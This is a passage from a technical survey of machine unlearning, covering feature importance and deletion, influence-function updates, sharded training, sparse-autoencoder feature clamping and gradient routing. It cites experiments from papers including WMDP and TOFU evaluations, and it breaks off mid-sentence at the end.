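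*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that when a feature with no effect on the outcome is correlated with other features, its shuffling score does not shrink to zero as the test set grows. When a fitted model gives the irrelevant feature slightly too much weight, it tends to give a correlated feature slightly too little, so the errors cancel. Shuffling the irrelevant feature breaks this cancellation and makes the feature look useful.

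One remedy, conditional feature importance, draws the replacement value from those that are plausible given the example's other features, so a man's record never gets a positive value for pregnancy. If two features are identical, the only plausible replacement for x₁ is the value it already had, so its score is zero, as it is for retraining. This method avoids fitting a second model for the outcome but requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Hooker and Mentch's other remedy trains a new model on the data with the feature's column shuffled. In their simulations, the methods based on retraining and on conditional replacement all ranked the features similarly.

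The choice of test can change practical decisions. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they retrained after shuffling, presumably because the dataset also records the month and a "feels like" temperature. Someone choosing features by the test without retraining might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more.

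Sara Hooker and colleagues applied the same reasoning to images in 2019 with a test called remove-and-retrain. They covered the pixels that an explanation method rated most important, retrained the classifier on the covered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Without retraining, accuracy could fall just because the classifier had never seen covered images.

Retraining can also mislead by making useful features look useless. In the example with identical features, x₁ and x₂ each have a LOCO score of zero, yet dropping both raises the error from 0 to 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, consider this a defect and propose a modified LOCO that reduces the effect of correlation. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing pairs of features together and retraining. Whether zero is the wrong answer depends on the question. It is correct for a company deciding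 whether to keep paying for one of two identical data feeds, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude from it that x has nothing to do with y.

Unrealistic combinations of feature values can help determine whether a particular trained model uses a feature at all. SHAP is a popular method that scores each feature's effect on a prediction by its Shapley value. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* shows that a small average score justifies discarding a feature if the average covers all combinations of the features' values, including combinations that never occur in the data.

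### What the remaining columns reveal

Identical features also show that retraining without a feature does not remove what the other features reveal about it. If x₁ is a person's age and x₂ is a copy of it, the model retrained without x₁ makes exactly the same predictions as the original, and its output reveals just as much about age. Real tables seldom contain exact copies, but a lender that deletes age may still have the length of each customer's credit history, the year they left school and their first name, all of which carry information about age.

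Information-theoretic feature unlearning has a stricter goal. The developer looks for the most accurate model whose output has little or no mutual information with the deleted feature. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. With two identical columns, only models that ignore both reach zero, so the error rises to 1. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the developer can subtract from x₂ the part that x₁ predicts and train on the remainder, which is independent of x₁ but has only 19% of the variance of x₂.

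A model that meets this target can therefore be much less accurate than one retrained without the age column, and such retraining would never produce it. A bank under an obligation not to discriminate by age might accept the lower accuracy. The stricter target is wrong for measuring what the age column contributed, because it also attributes to that column what the credit history would have supplied anyway.

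### Replacing the affected examples

Retraining for every deleted feature takes a lot of computation, so Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, adapted influence functions to approximate the result. Their motivating case is information spread over many examples, such as a celebrity's home address that appears in thousands of posts. Deleting all those posts would also remove a lot of harmless text. Instead, they estimate how the trained weights would change if each affected example z were replaced with a corrected version z̃ that has a different feature value, label or both.

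Removing a feature is harder to express this way, because the retrained model has fewer inputs than the trained one. A short lemma shows that setting the feature to zero throughout the training data and retraining gives a model equivalent to one retrained without the feature, if the model uses its inputs only through weighted sums. A zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, so both versions have the same loss for any setting of the other weights. The condition covers linear models and neural networks whose first layer computes weighted sums. It fails, for instance, for a model that first divides each row by its average, because the zero changes the average and therefore the other values.

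The lemma applies when a feature is set to zero in the data and the model is then retrained. It does not justify setting the feature's weight to zero in a model that is already trained. In the earlier example, doing that leaves x₂ with a weight of 0.5 when it should be 1.

To delete a feature, Warnecke and colleagues find the examples in which it is not zero, make corrected copies with a zero there, update the weights, and finally cut the unused input off the model. Let Z be the set of affected examples and G the sum of the gradients on the corrected examples minus the sum on the originals, both taken at the trained weights θ̂. The two updates are:

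- first-order: θ̂ − τG
- second-order: θ̂ − H⁻¹G

The first-order update is a single gradient step, and the developer has to choose its size, τ. The second-order update gets its step size from the curvature. If the set of corrected examples is empty, the second-order update becomes the influence-function update for deleting rows.

Deleting a feature raises the same question about the Hessian as deleting rows, and the consequences can be far worse. If the two identical columns from the earlier example are fitted by least squares with a ridge penalty of 1, and the squares in each column add up to 100, each trained weight is 0.4975. Retraining without x₁ gives x₂ a weight of 0.990. A first-order step with τ = 0.01 brings that weight to 0.995, close to the retrained value, but τ = 0.001 brings it only to 0.547. The second-order update, using the Hessian of the original data, gives x₂ a weight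 of 25.7.

This happens because moving weight from x₁ to x₂ made no difference to the fit while the columns were identical, so the original loss has almost no curvature in that direction, and the update divides by that curvature. After the correction, x₁ is zero everywhere and the curvature is quite different. With the Hessian of the corrected data, the update gives 0.990 exactly. Warnecke and colleagues derive their formula with the original data's Hessian, but their algorithm for large networks estimates the Hessian from the corrected data, and the proof of their error bound also uses the corrected data. A developer with strongly correlated features should use the corrected data's Hessian too, although a stored inverse Hessian can then no longer be reused for every request.

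### The certified bound

For losses that are curved everywhere and have a ridge penalty, the updates can carry the certified-removal guarantee. The noise it requires depends on the size of the gradient that remains on the corrected data after the update. Warnecke and colleagues give these upper limits for that gradient:

- first-order: (1 + τγn) γ_z M|Z|
- second-order: γ_z² γ″ M²|Z|² / λ²

Here n is the number of training examples, |Z| the number that change, M the sum of the largest changes to each feature, and λ the strength of the penalty. The constants γ, γ_z and γ″ bound how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change. Doubling |Z| doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

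The first limit is smallest at τ = 0, when the developer leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't show that the first-order update helps. Evidence for that has to come from experiments. The second limit is too low because its proof adds up the change in curvature over all the corrected data, including the n − |Z| examples that stayed the same. It needs an extra factor of n. The published proof has an extra factor of |Z| at that step, but the final line omits it. If a feature affects a fixed share of the examples and nothing else changes, the corrected limit grows with the cube of the dataset's size.

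### Experiments on tables and text

Warnecke and colleagues tested the updates on logistic regressions for four datasets. They averaged the results over 100 random choices of what to delete. The times are for changes to 100 features or feature values:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Change | Retraining | Second-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 33,716 | 4,902 | Remove personal names from the vocabulary | 1.52 s | 5.42 s |
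| Malware | 49,226 | 2,081 | Remove web addresses found in Android apps | 6.82 s | 0.63 s |
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 81 | Set marital status, sex or race to 0 for some people | 2.94 s | 0.03 s |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Set age, body mass index or sex to 0 for some people | 0.0067 s | 0.0002 s |

Only the spam and malware experiments delete whole columns. The other two experiments correct values for a few randomly chosen people, which is closer to deleting rows.

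The second-order update left a gradient about ten times smaller than the other approximate methods did on every dataset except Adult. It was slower than retraining on the spam data, because the time to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and a logistic regression is quick to train anyway. On the malware data the inversion took about 90% of the update's running time. The first-order update needs no Hessian and took 0.02 seconds there. (These runtimes imply larger speed-ups than the factors of 4 and 90 printed beside them in the paper.)

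Without noise, deleting or changing 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. With enough noise for a strict guarantee (ε = 0.1, with a 1% allowance for exceptions), the second-order update stayed close to retraining for up to 60 features, while most of the other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. On the spam and malware data, accuracy fell steeply as more columns were removed. Warnecke and colleagues set the noise from the errors they measured on 100 sampled combinations of features, so a combination outside the sample could leave a larger error than the noise would hide.

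Splitting the data into shards, as SISA does, helps little with deleting a feature, because it saves time only if some shards contain none of the affected examples and don't need retraining. With 20 shards and 150 affected examples scattered at random, the probability that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shards is unaffected is below 1%. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the dataset. A common surname can easily appear in 150 emails, and deleting a column such as age affects every shard because every example has a value for it.

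In their language-model experiment on memorised text, they planted a sentence containing a telephone number in *Alice in Wonderland*, then trained a small recurrent network of 3.3 million parameters to predict the book one character at a time. The trained network completed the sentence with that number. The preceding characters are the features and the next character is the label, so changing the text changes both. The corrected examples replaced the digits with ordinary words from the book.

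To test the deletion, they ranked the planted number among all possible numbers of the same length by how likely the network was to produce it. Their measure, exposure, is high when the number is near the top of the ranking and close to zero when it is near the bottom. Both updates brought exposure below 0.001, although this was the best result from three replacement phrases tried for each number. One more pass of ordinary training on the corrected text left exposure high enough for an attacker to extract the number. After the second-order update, the network completed the sentence with other phrases in the style of the book rather than reciting the replacement.

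The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the second-order update was 28 times faster even though it ran on a CPU while retraining ran on a GPU. Accuracy began to decline as the number of affected characters approached 2,000, and Warnecke and colleagues say their method cannot handle changes to millions of data points. The guarantee does not apply to this network because its loss is not convex. A low exposure shows that the number is hard to extract, but not that the network resembles a retrained one.

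### Shuffling the feature and training further

In *Feature Unlearning*, Yang, Li and Wang (2025) use a method that doesn't involve a Hessian. They randomly shuffle the unwanted feature's values across the examples, leave everything else in place, and continue training the existing model on the result with the original loss. This is Hooker and Mentch's test of shuffling and relearning, except that training starts from the existing model.

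In the example with identical columns, the shuffled x₁ is noise, and each training step moves weight from it to x₂. With gradient steps of size 0.1, each weight closes 10% of its remaining distance to its retrained value per step. Both weights start at 0.5, reach 0.17 and 0.83 after ten steps, and are within 0.003 of 0 and 1 after fifty.

In theory, shuffling makes the feature independent of both the label and the remaining features, so its mutual information with them is zero. In a finite table, some correlation remains by chance, typically about 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Yang and colleagues also prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that the remaining features almost surely have the same Shapley values in the unlearned model as in a retrained one, so each contributes the same share to the predictions. In practice, this requires enough training, as the weights of 0.17 and 0.83 illustrate.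 These guarantees do not cover what the remaining columns reveal about the deleted one, because shuffling leaves those columns unchanged.

In experiments on six tabular datasets with three types of neural network, Yang and colleagues removed the most important or second most important feature. They report accuracy close to that of the retrained models in about a tenth of the training time. Shuffling the deleted feature again at test time hardly changed the predictions, and a membership inference attack did no better than guessing.

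*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping (2024)* uses a similar shortcut to measure importance. It also starts from the trained model to fit one without the feature, and stops early to save time. In simulations with 5,000 examples, masking inflated the scores for neural networks and boosted decision trees more and more as the correlation between features rose, while the shortened retraining stayed accurate. Approximately deleting a feature can thus also measure its contribution well, as long as the other weights have time to adjust.

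### Features in images and text

A nose covers different pixels in each photograph, so its shape can't be deleted like a column in a table. Retraining without it would require editing every photograph. Yang and colleagues did roughly that with a collection of celebrity portraits, by exchanging the region around the nose or eyes between pictures. They then continued training a network that classified the portraits by gender. The network averaged 97.3% after 20 passes through the data and 99.1% after 100 on an index that compares its accuracy with that of a retrained model.

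Other methods remove the feature from the network's internal activity. *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning Based on Explainable Techniques* (Xu, 2025) covers the case where the training pictures have labels for the unwanted feature, such as "mouth slightly open". A second network, the adversary, learns to predict that label from the first network's internal activity, while the first network learns to prevent accurate predictions and still do its own task. If the adversary does no better than chance, it can't detect the feature in that activity, though a stronger adversary might. This is closer to the information-theoretic target than to retraining, since it also suppresses clues to the feature from elsewhere in the picture.

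Without labels, Xu uses interpretability methods to find the part of the network's intermediate output that responds to the feature, and removes it. Success is then hard to measure. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024), which presents the same approach, compares the model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy falls considerably if the feature matters for the task and hardly at all otherwise. But damage to another useful feature would also lower accuracy, and the paper relies partly on visualisations to check that the right feature was removed.

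*Ferrari*, by Gu, Ong and colleagues, addresses feature deletion in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Influence-based deletion would need the other clients to take part, so *Ferrari* instead reduces the model's sensitivity to the feature, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes. Low sensitivity is necessary but not sufficient for matching a retrained model. If two identical columns carry equal weight, zeroing the weight on x₁ makes the sensitivity to x₁ exactly zero but halves every prediction.

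In text, a feature can be a stretch of words. In *When Retain Constraints Conflict*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) turn medical and census records into text that lists each column name with its value, and train language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to make predictions from it. To delete a feature, they push the model's internal activity at the words stating its name and value towards a fixed random direction. A second term in the loss keeps the activity on retained records close to what it was before.

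These two aims conflict because all the records have the same format. The model's behaviour on a retained record with similar values may depend on the column the developer wants to delete, and preserving that behaviour then preserves the use of the column. Liu and colleagues measure how far each retained record lies from the forget set, in units of the forget set's spread, and drop the nearest ones from the preservation term. The resulting models were closer to retrained models than those produced by general methods for language models, most clearly when the forget set overlapped heavily with the rest of the data. With less overlap, simpler methods were sometimes enough.

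## Deleting internal features, weights and modules

A developer can remove part of the network itself instead of editing the training data. Some methods do this to an ordinary trained model. They use the forget set to find the directions, weights or internal features that seem to carry its effect, then remove or weaken them. These methods need no planning before training, but they depend on a guess about where the effect lies. Other methods fix the location before training by letting certain data affect only a part of the network that the developer can later remove. Deletion is then easy, but the developer must know beforehand which data might have to go, and the model is usually less accurate or takes more compute.

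### Erasing directions from the feature space

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. In *ESC* (CVPR 2025), Lee, Park and colleagues found that most unlearning methods mainly change the last layer. They used nine existing methods to delete one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After each deletion, they froze the extractor and trained a new last layer on it. For eight of the nine methods, the new layer recognised more than 80% of the deleted pictures.

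Their own method, Erasing Space Concept (ESC), works on the extractor's output:

1. Pass the forget set through the extractor and collect the feature vectors in a matrix, Z.
2. Factor the matrix as Z = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in feature space, sorted by how much of the forget set's activity lies along them.
3. Drop the first few percent of these directions. From then on, project every feature vector onto the remaining directions before it reaches the last layer.

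This takes one pass through the forget set and no training. Suppose there are two features and the erased direction is (0.6, 0.8). A deleted picture with features (3, 4) lies along that direction, so it becomes (0, 0). A picture from another class with features (5, 0) has a component of 3 along it and becomes (3.2, −2.4). The side effects therefore depend on how much the classes overlap. In the original network they overlapped a lot, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the features of any two classes.

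To limit the damage, a variant called ESC-T learns a mask over the individual entries of U instead of dropping whole directions. All mask entries start at 1. Training adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget examples that the classifier still gets right, and stops once the classifier gets every forget example wrong or after a set number of steps. A threshold then turns each entry into 0 or 1. Neither version needs the retain set.

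These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after deleting one class:

| Model | Deleted class | Other classes, new pictures | Deleted class, with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 86.6% | 98.4% |
| Retrained | 0% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| ESC | 9.5% | 85.6% | 8.5% |
| ESC-T | 0% | 86.1% | 29.5% |

The other classes are hardly affected. But the last column shows that both versions erase more than retraining does, because a retrained extractor learns things from the other nine classes that also help with the tenth. Lee and colleagues want this extra erasure, arguing that a user who asks for deletion will not care whether the model's remaining ability came from somebody else's data. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this goal unlearning rather than untraining.

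ESC is less successful at deleting a random 10% of the pictures. Accuracy on the deleted pictures, which deletion should affect most directly, was 100% for the ESC model and 95.6% for the retrained model. Random pictures from all ten classes presumably have much the same main directions as the rest of the data, so the projection has little to distinguish them by. Even so, ESC's average gap from the retrained model across four measures of accuracy and privacy was 1.45 percentage points, the smallest of any method compared, and it took about two seconds, while retraining took 45 minutes.

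### Choosing weights by their gradients

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn* (short for saliency unlearning), look for the forget set's effect in individual weights. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set and select the half of the weights where it is largest in absolute value. They then give the forget examples random wrong labels and fine-tune the selected weights on them, rather than setting those weights to zero. The loss includes a second term to preserve accuracy on the retain set. The other half of the weights stays fixed.

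When SalUn deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, its average gap from retraining over four measures was 1.15 points, compared with 7.15 for random labelling without SalUn's mask. SalUn took under 3 minutes, while retraining took 43. When it deleted half the data, the average gap grew to 2.65 points and accuracy on the retain set fell to 94.3%, compared with 100% for a retrained model.

It is unclear why this mask should find the right weights. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, as in the derivation of the Newton step. Each weight's gradient is then equally large for both sets, up to a constant factor, so the mask would be the same if the developer wanted to delete the retain set instead. Real training stops short of an exact minimum and often includes a penalty on the weights, so the two masks will differ somewhat. Still, a large gradient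 on the forget set does not show that a weight matters *only* to the forget set.

The mask does seem to help in image generators. When Fan and colleagues deleted the class "airplane" from a small diffusion model, a random mask led to noisy images and spoiled some of the other classes, while the gradient mask avoided both problems. They could compare these results with a retrained model. Retraining the much larger Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so they instead checked whether the unwanted behaviour had gone. Averaged over ten deleted classes, a separate classifier failed to find the deleted class in 99.8% of the images generated from its name. This is evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show what a model trained without those pictures would have generated.

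Selective synaptic dampening avoids the cancelling gradients. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, square the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative ones can't offset each other. The result is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard estimate of how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. Let F_S be a weight's value on the forget set and F_D its value on all the training data. The method changes only the weights for which

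F_S > αF_D,

and multiplies each of them by λF_D/F_S, or by 1 if that is smaller. With the settings α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set as to the data overall shrinks to a twentieth of its size. A weight that is five times as important stays as it was. No further training follows, and the developer can compute F_D once and then discard the training data.

Foster and colleagues deleted the class "rocket" from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, by changing 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, as it does with retraining. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, compared with 72.8% for the retrained model. The procedure took two minutes, while retraining took half an hour.

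Dampening worked less well for narrower deletions. Foster and colleagues used another network that sorted the same pictures into 20 broad groups, and deleted only the pictures of the sea from one group. A retrained model still put 91.5% of those pictures in the right group, since the group's other pictures look similar, but the dampened model got only 75.4% right. When they deleted 100 random pictures from CIFAR-10, the dampened model got 93.6% of them right and the retrained one 94.1%. The untouched model was also close, at 95.3%, so this result is weak evidence that the deletion worked. Dampening also lowered accuracy on the remaining data from 90.7% to 88.7%.

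The selection rule also limits the size of the forget set. If S makes up a fraction q of the data and F_D is an average over all of it, F_D is at least qF_S, so the ratio F_S/F_D cannot exceed 1/q. With α = 10, a forget set containing a tenth of the data or more cannot change any weights. The developer would have to lower α, which would let the method change weights that also matter for the other data. Foster and colleagues note that unlearning experiments typically delete no more than 5–10% of the data, and they leave larger deletions to future work. Their method has no guarantee, and because it has no repair step, accuracy must eventually decline as deletion requests continue.

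Because gradients describe tiny changes to a weight and ablation is a large one, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) measure the effects of ablation directly in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their image classifier has 22,720 filters, small groups of weights that each respond to some pattern. They set a random 5% of the filters to zero, recorded how far the correct class led the others on a given picture, and repeated this 100,000 times. A linear regression on the results gives each filter a score for that picture. On new random ablations, predictions based on these scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.34 for scores obtained by switching off one filter at a time.

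To delete a class, Shah and colleagues zero the filters whose scores are much higher for that class than for other pictures. Zeroing just eight filters cut accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. That drop is measured against the same model before the edit, not against a model trained without fences. The researchers also warn that ablating a filter is not the same as removing it. Zeroing a filter gives the later layers inputs of a kind they did not receive in training, just as a grey square over part of a photograph gives a model an unfamiliar input.

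### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer of a language model as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

h ≈ b + Σ z_q d_q.

Here h is the layer's activity, b is a constant, d_q is the direction of internal feature q, and z_q is how active that feature is. Most of the z_q are zero for any given word. Researchers can often see what kind of text activates a feature, so a feature that responds to biology seems like an obvious one to switch off to reduce the model's knowledge of biology.

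*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried this on two small Gemma models. It used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and kept only those that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For one model, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

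One feature responded to text about mutation and natural selection. Setting it to zero whenever it became active made no noticeable difference on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Presumably the model could reach the answer without this feature. Setting it to about −10 began to lower the probability, and by −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. The feature's activity had never risen above 11 on the benchmark's text, so setting it to −20 is a strong push in the opposite direction rather than a way of turning it off.

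It isn't clear that the result matches the behavior of a model that never learned the answer. Such a model might guess and be right under about 6 of the 24 orderings, or it might have learned a wrong answer and choose it consistently. Farrell and colleagues note that these outcomes are quite different but don't decide which is more desirable. A retrained model would show which outcome deletion should produce, but they did not have one.

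To delete more than one topic, they discarded every feature active on more than about 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text and, from the rest, chose those most often active on text about bioweapons. Clamping 10 to 20 of these to negative values removed a large part of the model's ability to answer the questions. They compared this with representation misdirection (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights so that hazardous text produces activity in a random direction. When the two methods removed a similar amount of weapons knowledge, clamping damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less.

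Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the chosen directions mattered. They kept the biology features as triggers but pushed the activity along the directions of other, random features. This worked much worse on the newer Gemma model but just as well on the older one. In the older model, the features may therefore have served only to detect biology, and any sufficiently large disturbance may have been enough to cause the unlearning.

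Papers from 2025 onward kept the basic approach and varied the intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that clamping features conditionally works for unlearning. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, describe two more interventions. One edits the feature values and passes the autoencoder's whole reconstruction of h to the next layer, and the other uses the features' directions to restrict how fine-tuning may change the weights. They found that passing on the reconstruction made the model worse even before they removed any feature, because the autoencoder does not reproduce h perfectly.

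Their own work tries to delete something narrower, the facts about a single person. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whom the model knows only from fine-tuning. Retraining is practical here because it only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted authors. Ordinary autoencoder features were too unselective, since the features that responded to the deleted authors also responded to the others.

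This is partly because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce as much of the activity as possible, and most of the activity has nothing to do with any one author. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three main directions of the background held about 329 times as much variation as the three main directions of the forget set after the background was removed. At that ratio, capturing one more percent of the background improves the reconstruction more than three times as much as capturing everything specific to the forget set.

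Zehavi and colleagues therefore add a second objective. They create many versions of each author's facts by paraphrasing them and by translating them into other languages and back. They then train the autoencoder to use similar features for all versions of the same author's facts, and different features for retained text. Selectivity, a feature's average activity on an author divided by its average on the background, rose from about 1.9 to 24.5 for the top five features. They delete the authors by subtracting the selected features' contribution from h whenever those features become active.

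In the tuning runs, Zehavi and colleagues scored each method by the probability of correct answers about authors outside the forget set, minus the probability of correct answers about the deleted authors. On Qwen, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.07, while the new one and RMU both scored 0.53. They also fine-tuned reference models without the deleted authors, but their main comparison plots forgetting against general usefulness, not distance from those models. They state explicitly that the method isn't certified deletion. The filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who removes it gets the original model back.

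*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the features in place and trains a linear classifier on them to tell forget-set text from retain-set text. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, the model replies "I don't know." On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from about 32% to 0% for two small models. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. Some false positives occurred because the classifier had learned to react to stylistic cues, such as openings like "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set.

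Someone who knows nothing about cybersecurity gets about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, so a score of 0% shows strong suppression but poor imitation of a model that never learned the subject. On TOFU, Li and colleagues tested whether the model's answers had the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the deleted authors. The p-value was 0.01%, lower than for any of the four weight-changing methods, which scored between 1.4% and 3.7%. On a version for reasoning models, where a higher score means that less of the deleted answers remains, the retrained model scored 52% and the model produced by their method scored 97%. This gap may not matter if the aim is to stop a deployed model from discussing something, but using the method to measure what the deleted authors' data contributed would give a large overestimate.

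### Training in shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) in *Machine Unlearning*. Networks trained on separate shards of the data vote on each prediction, and a deletion requires retraining only the networks whose shards it affects. Scattered deletions, such as those made to delete a feature, soon require retraining most of the networks. With 20 shards, 20 random deletions affect 64% of the shards on average, and 60 affect 95%. A developer who can tell which users are likely to withdraw can reduce retraining by putting their data in the same few shards.

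Slicing also saves some time within each shard. The network trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on the first three, and the developer saves a copy of the network after every stage. If the deleted example was in the seventh slice, training restarts from the copy saved after the sixth. The late stages use the most data and nearly always have to be repeated, so the saving is modest. If each stage takes time in proportion to its data, ten slices cut the average time to retrain a shard by 30%, and the saving can't exceed a third however many slices are used.

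Bourtoule and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4.63 times over full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. Each network trains on only a fraction of the data, which reduces accuracy most on hard tasks with few examples per class. The developer also has to store all the networks and their intermediate copies.

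In return, the deletion is exact, though only by comparison with sharded training. One large network retrained on all the remaining data would probably be more accurate. The guarantee also covers only the copies that the developer knows about. If the same paragraph sits unnoticed in another shard, the network trained on that shard will still have learned from it. (Some ensembles use a similar division by source to measure what each source contributes.)

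### A separate set of weights for user data

Mixed-privacy forgetting uses one network and divides its weights by where their training data came from. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, assume that the developer has some core data that nobody will ask to delete, such as a public collection of photographs, and some user data that might have to go. They train an ordinary network on the core data and freeze it. The full model then adds a correction learned from the user data:

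f(x) = f_core(x) + ∇f_core(x) · w_user.

The gradient ∇f_core(x) describes how the output for x would change if the core weights changed slightly, and w_user is the change to those weights that best fits the user data. The model's output can still depend on the image in complicated ways, but it is linear in w_user.

To delete all the user data, the developer sets w_user to zero, leaving only the core network, which was never trained on that data. Zeroing is exact here, unlike in the case of a single column of a table, because the core weights were trained without w_user and never depended on it.

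Deleting part of the user data takes more work. The loss for w_user is squared error with a ridge penalty, so its curvature is constant and one Newton step gives the retrained weights. The Hessian is far too big to store for a deep network, though, let alone invert. Golatkar and colleagues get around this by looking for the vector v that minimises

½vᵀHv − gᵀv,

where H and g are the Hessian and gradient on the retained user data. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives Hv = g, so the minimum is at v = H⁻¹g, which is exactly the step to subtract. Gradient descent can approach it using only products of H with a vector, which are cheap to compute. Since it stops slightly short, they add random noise to the weights to hide the remaining error.

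They tested this with a ResNet-50, a common image network, on six image datasets, deleting 10% of the user data in ten separate requests. Each request needed two or three passes through the data, compared with 50 for retraining, which made it 16 to 25 times faster. They compared the result with a retrained model on error rates, on a membership inference attack, and on how many training steps each model needed to learn the deleted images again. The last test is the hardest to pass because it draws on everything in the weights. They found the two models indistinguishable on all three tests, while an earlier method that adds noise according to Fisher information failed.

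The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same pictures, and clearly more accurate than one in which only the last layer was fine-tuned. A forward pass takes roughly twice as much computation. A stronger ridge penalty makes deletion more reliable but lowers accuracy. Results also depend heavily on the quality of the core data. In an aircraft recognition task, moving 30% of the aircraft pictures into the core improved both accuracy and deletion, but made those pictures permanent. A user's photograph that ends up in the core by mistake is also permanent, because zeroing w_user does not remove its influence.

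### Routing gradients into removable weights

Both SISA and mixed-privacy forgetting depend on the developer sorting the data correctly beforehand. That is hard for a language model's training text, where passages about a topic such as virology appear in millions of unlabelled documents. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed gradient routing in *Gradient Routing* (2024), and it is designed to cope with incomplete labels. The developer sets aside some of the network's weights as removable. When a training example is labelled, its gradient changes only these weights. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero and can then fine-tune the model briefly on other data to repair any damage.

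Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text marked for removal updates only the removable weights.
- Text marked as safe passes through the network with the removable weights switched off, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
- Unmarked text trains the whole network in the usual way.

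Unmarked text about virology teaches the permanent weights only part of what the marked text was kept from teaching them, because the removable weights learn from both kinds of text. Suppose a model's output is a + b, where a is permanent and b is removable. Every unwanted example has a target output of 1, and half of these examples are marked. Both weights start at zero and training takes small steps. Every example changes b, but only the unmarked half changes a, so b grows twice as fast. Learning stops when a + b reaches 1, at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Removing b leaves an output of 1/3, or 0.09 if 90% of the examples are marked.

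Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the removable weights have learned something from marked text, unmarked text on the same subject produces little error, so it changes the permanent weights little. In one experiment, they routed the gradients for the single word "California" to one dimension of a language model's activity. That dimension also came to affect related words, including the names of other American states.

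The obvious alternative is to filter out the marked text before training. In the small calculation, filtering achieves nothing, because the unmarked half is enough to teach the full output of 1. Shilov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tried to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. Restoring the removed knowledge by fine-tuning also took seven times as many steps after selective gradient masking as after RMU.

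This approach requires a network large enough to work without the removable weights, and the compute used to train those weights doesn't improve the final model. The developer also has to decide what to mark before an expensive training run, and changing that decision later requires another run.

Absorption complicates the comparison with retraining. If S is the marked half of the examples, the retrained model is the filtered one, which outputs 1, whereas routing and removal give 1/3. A developer who wants the subject gone will prefer the lower output, but it is a poor estimate of what the marked examples contributed. It attributes two thirds of the output to them, although leaving them out and retraining would not have changed the output.

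## Why a deletion can differ from retraining

Many of the errors described so far came from rough approximations, such as an outdated Hessian or a mask over the wrong weights, and better methods can reduce them. Other differences from retraining are harder to remove. A retrained model can learn something that the original never learned. The effect of a deletion can depend on the order of the training data. Information about the deleted data can also remain in a model whose outputs look right.

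### Retraining can learn a new feature

It seems natural that a model trained on less data would know less. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that deleting a small part of the data can instead make retraining learn a feature that the original model lacked. In their construction, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two clues to it:

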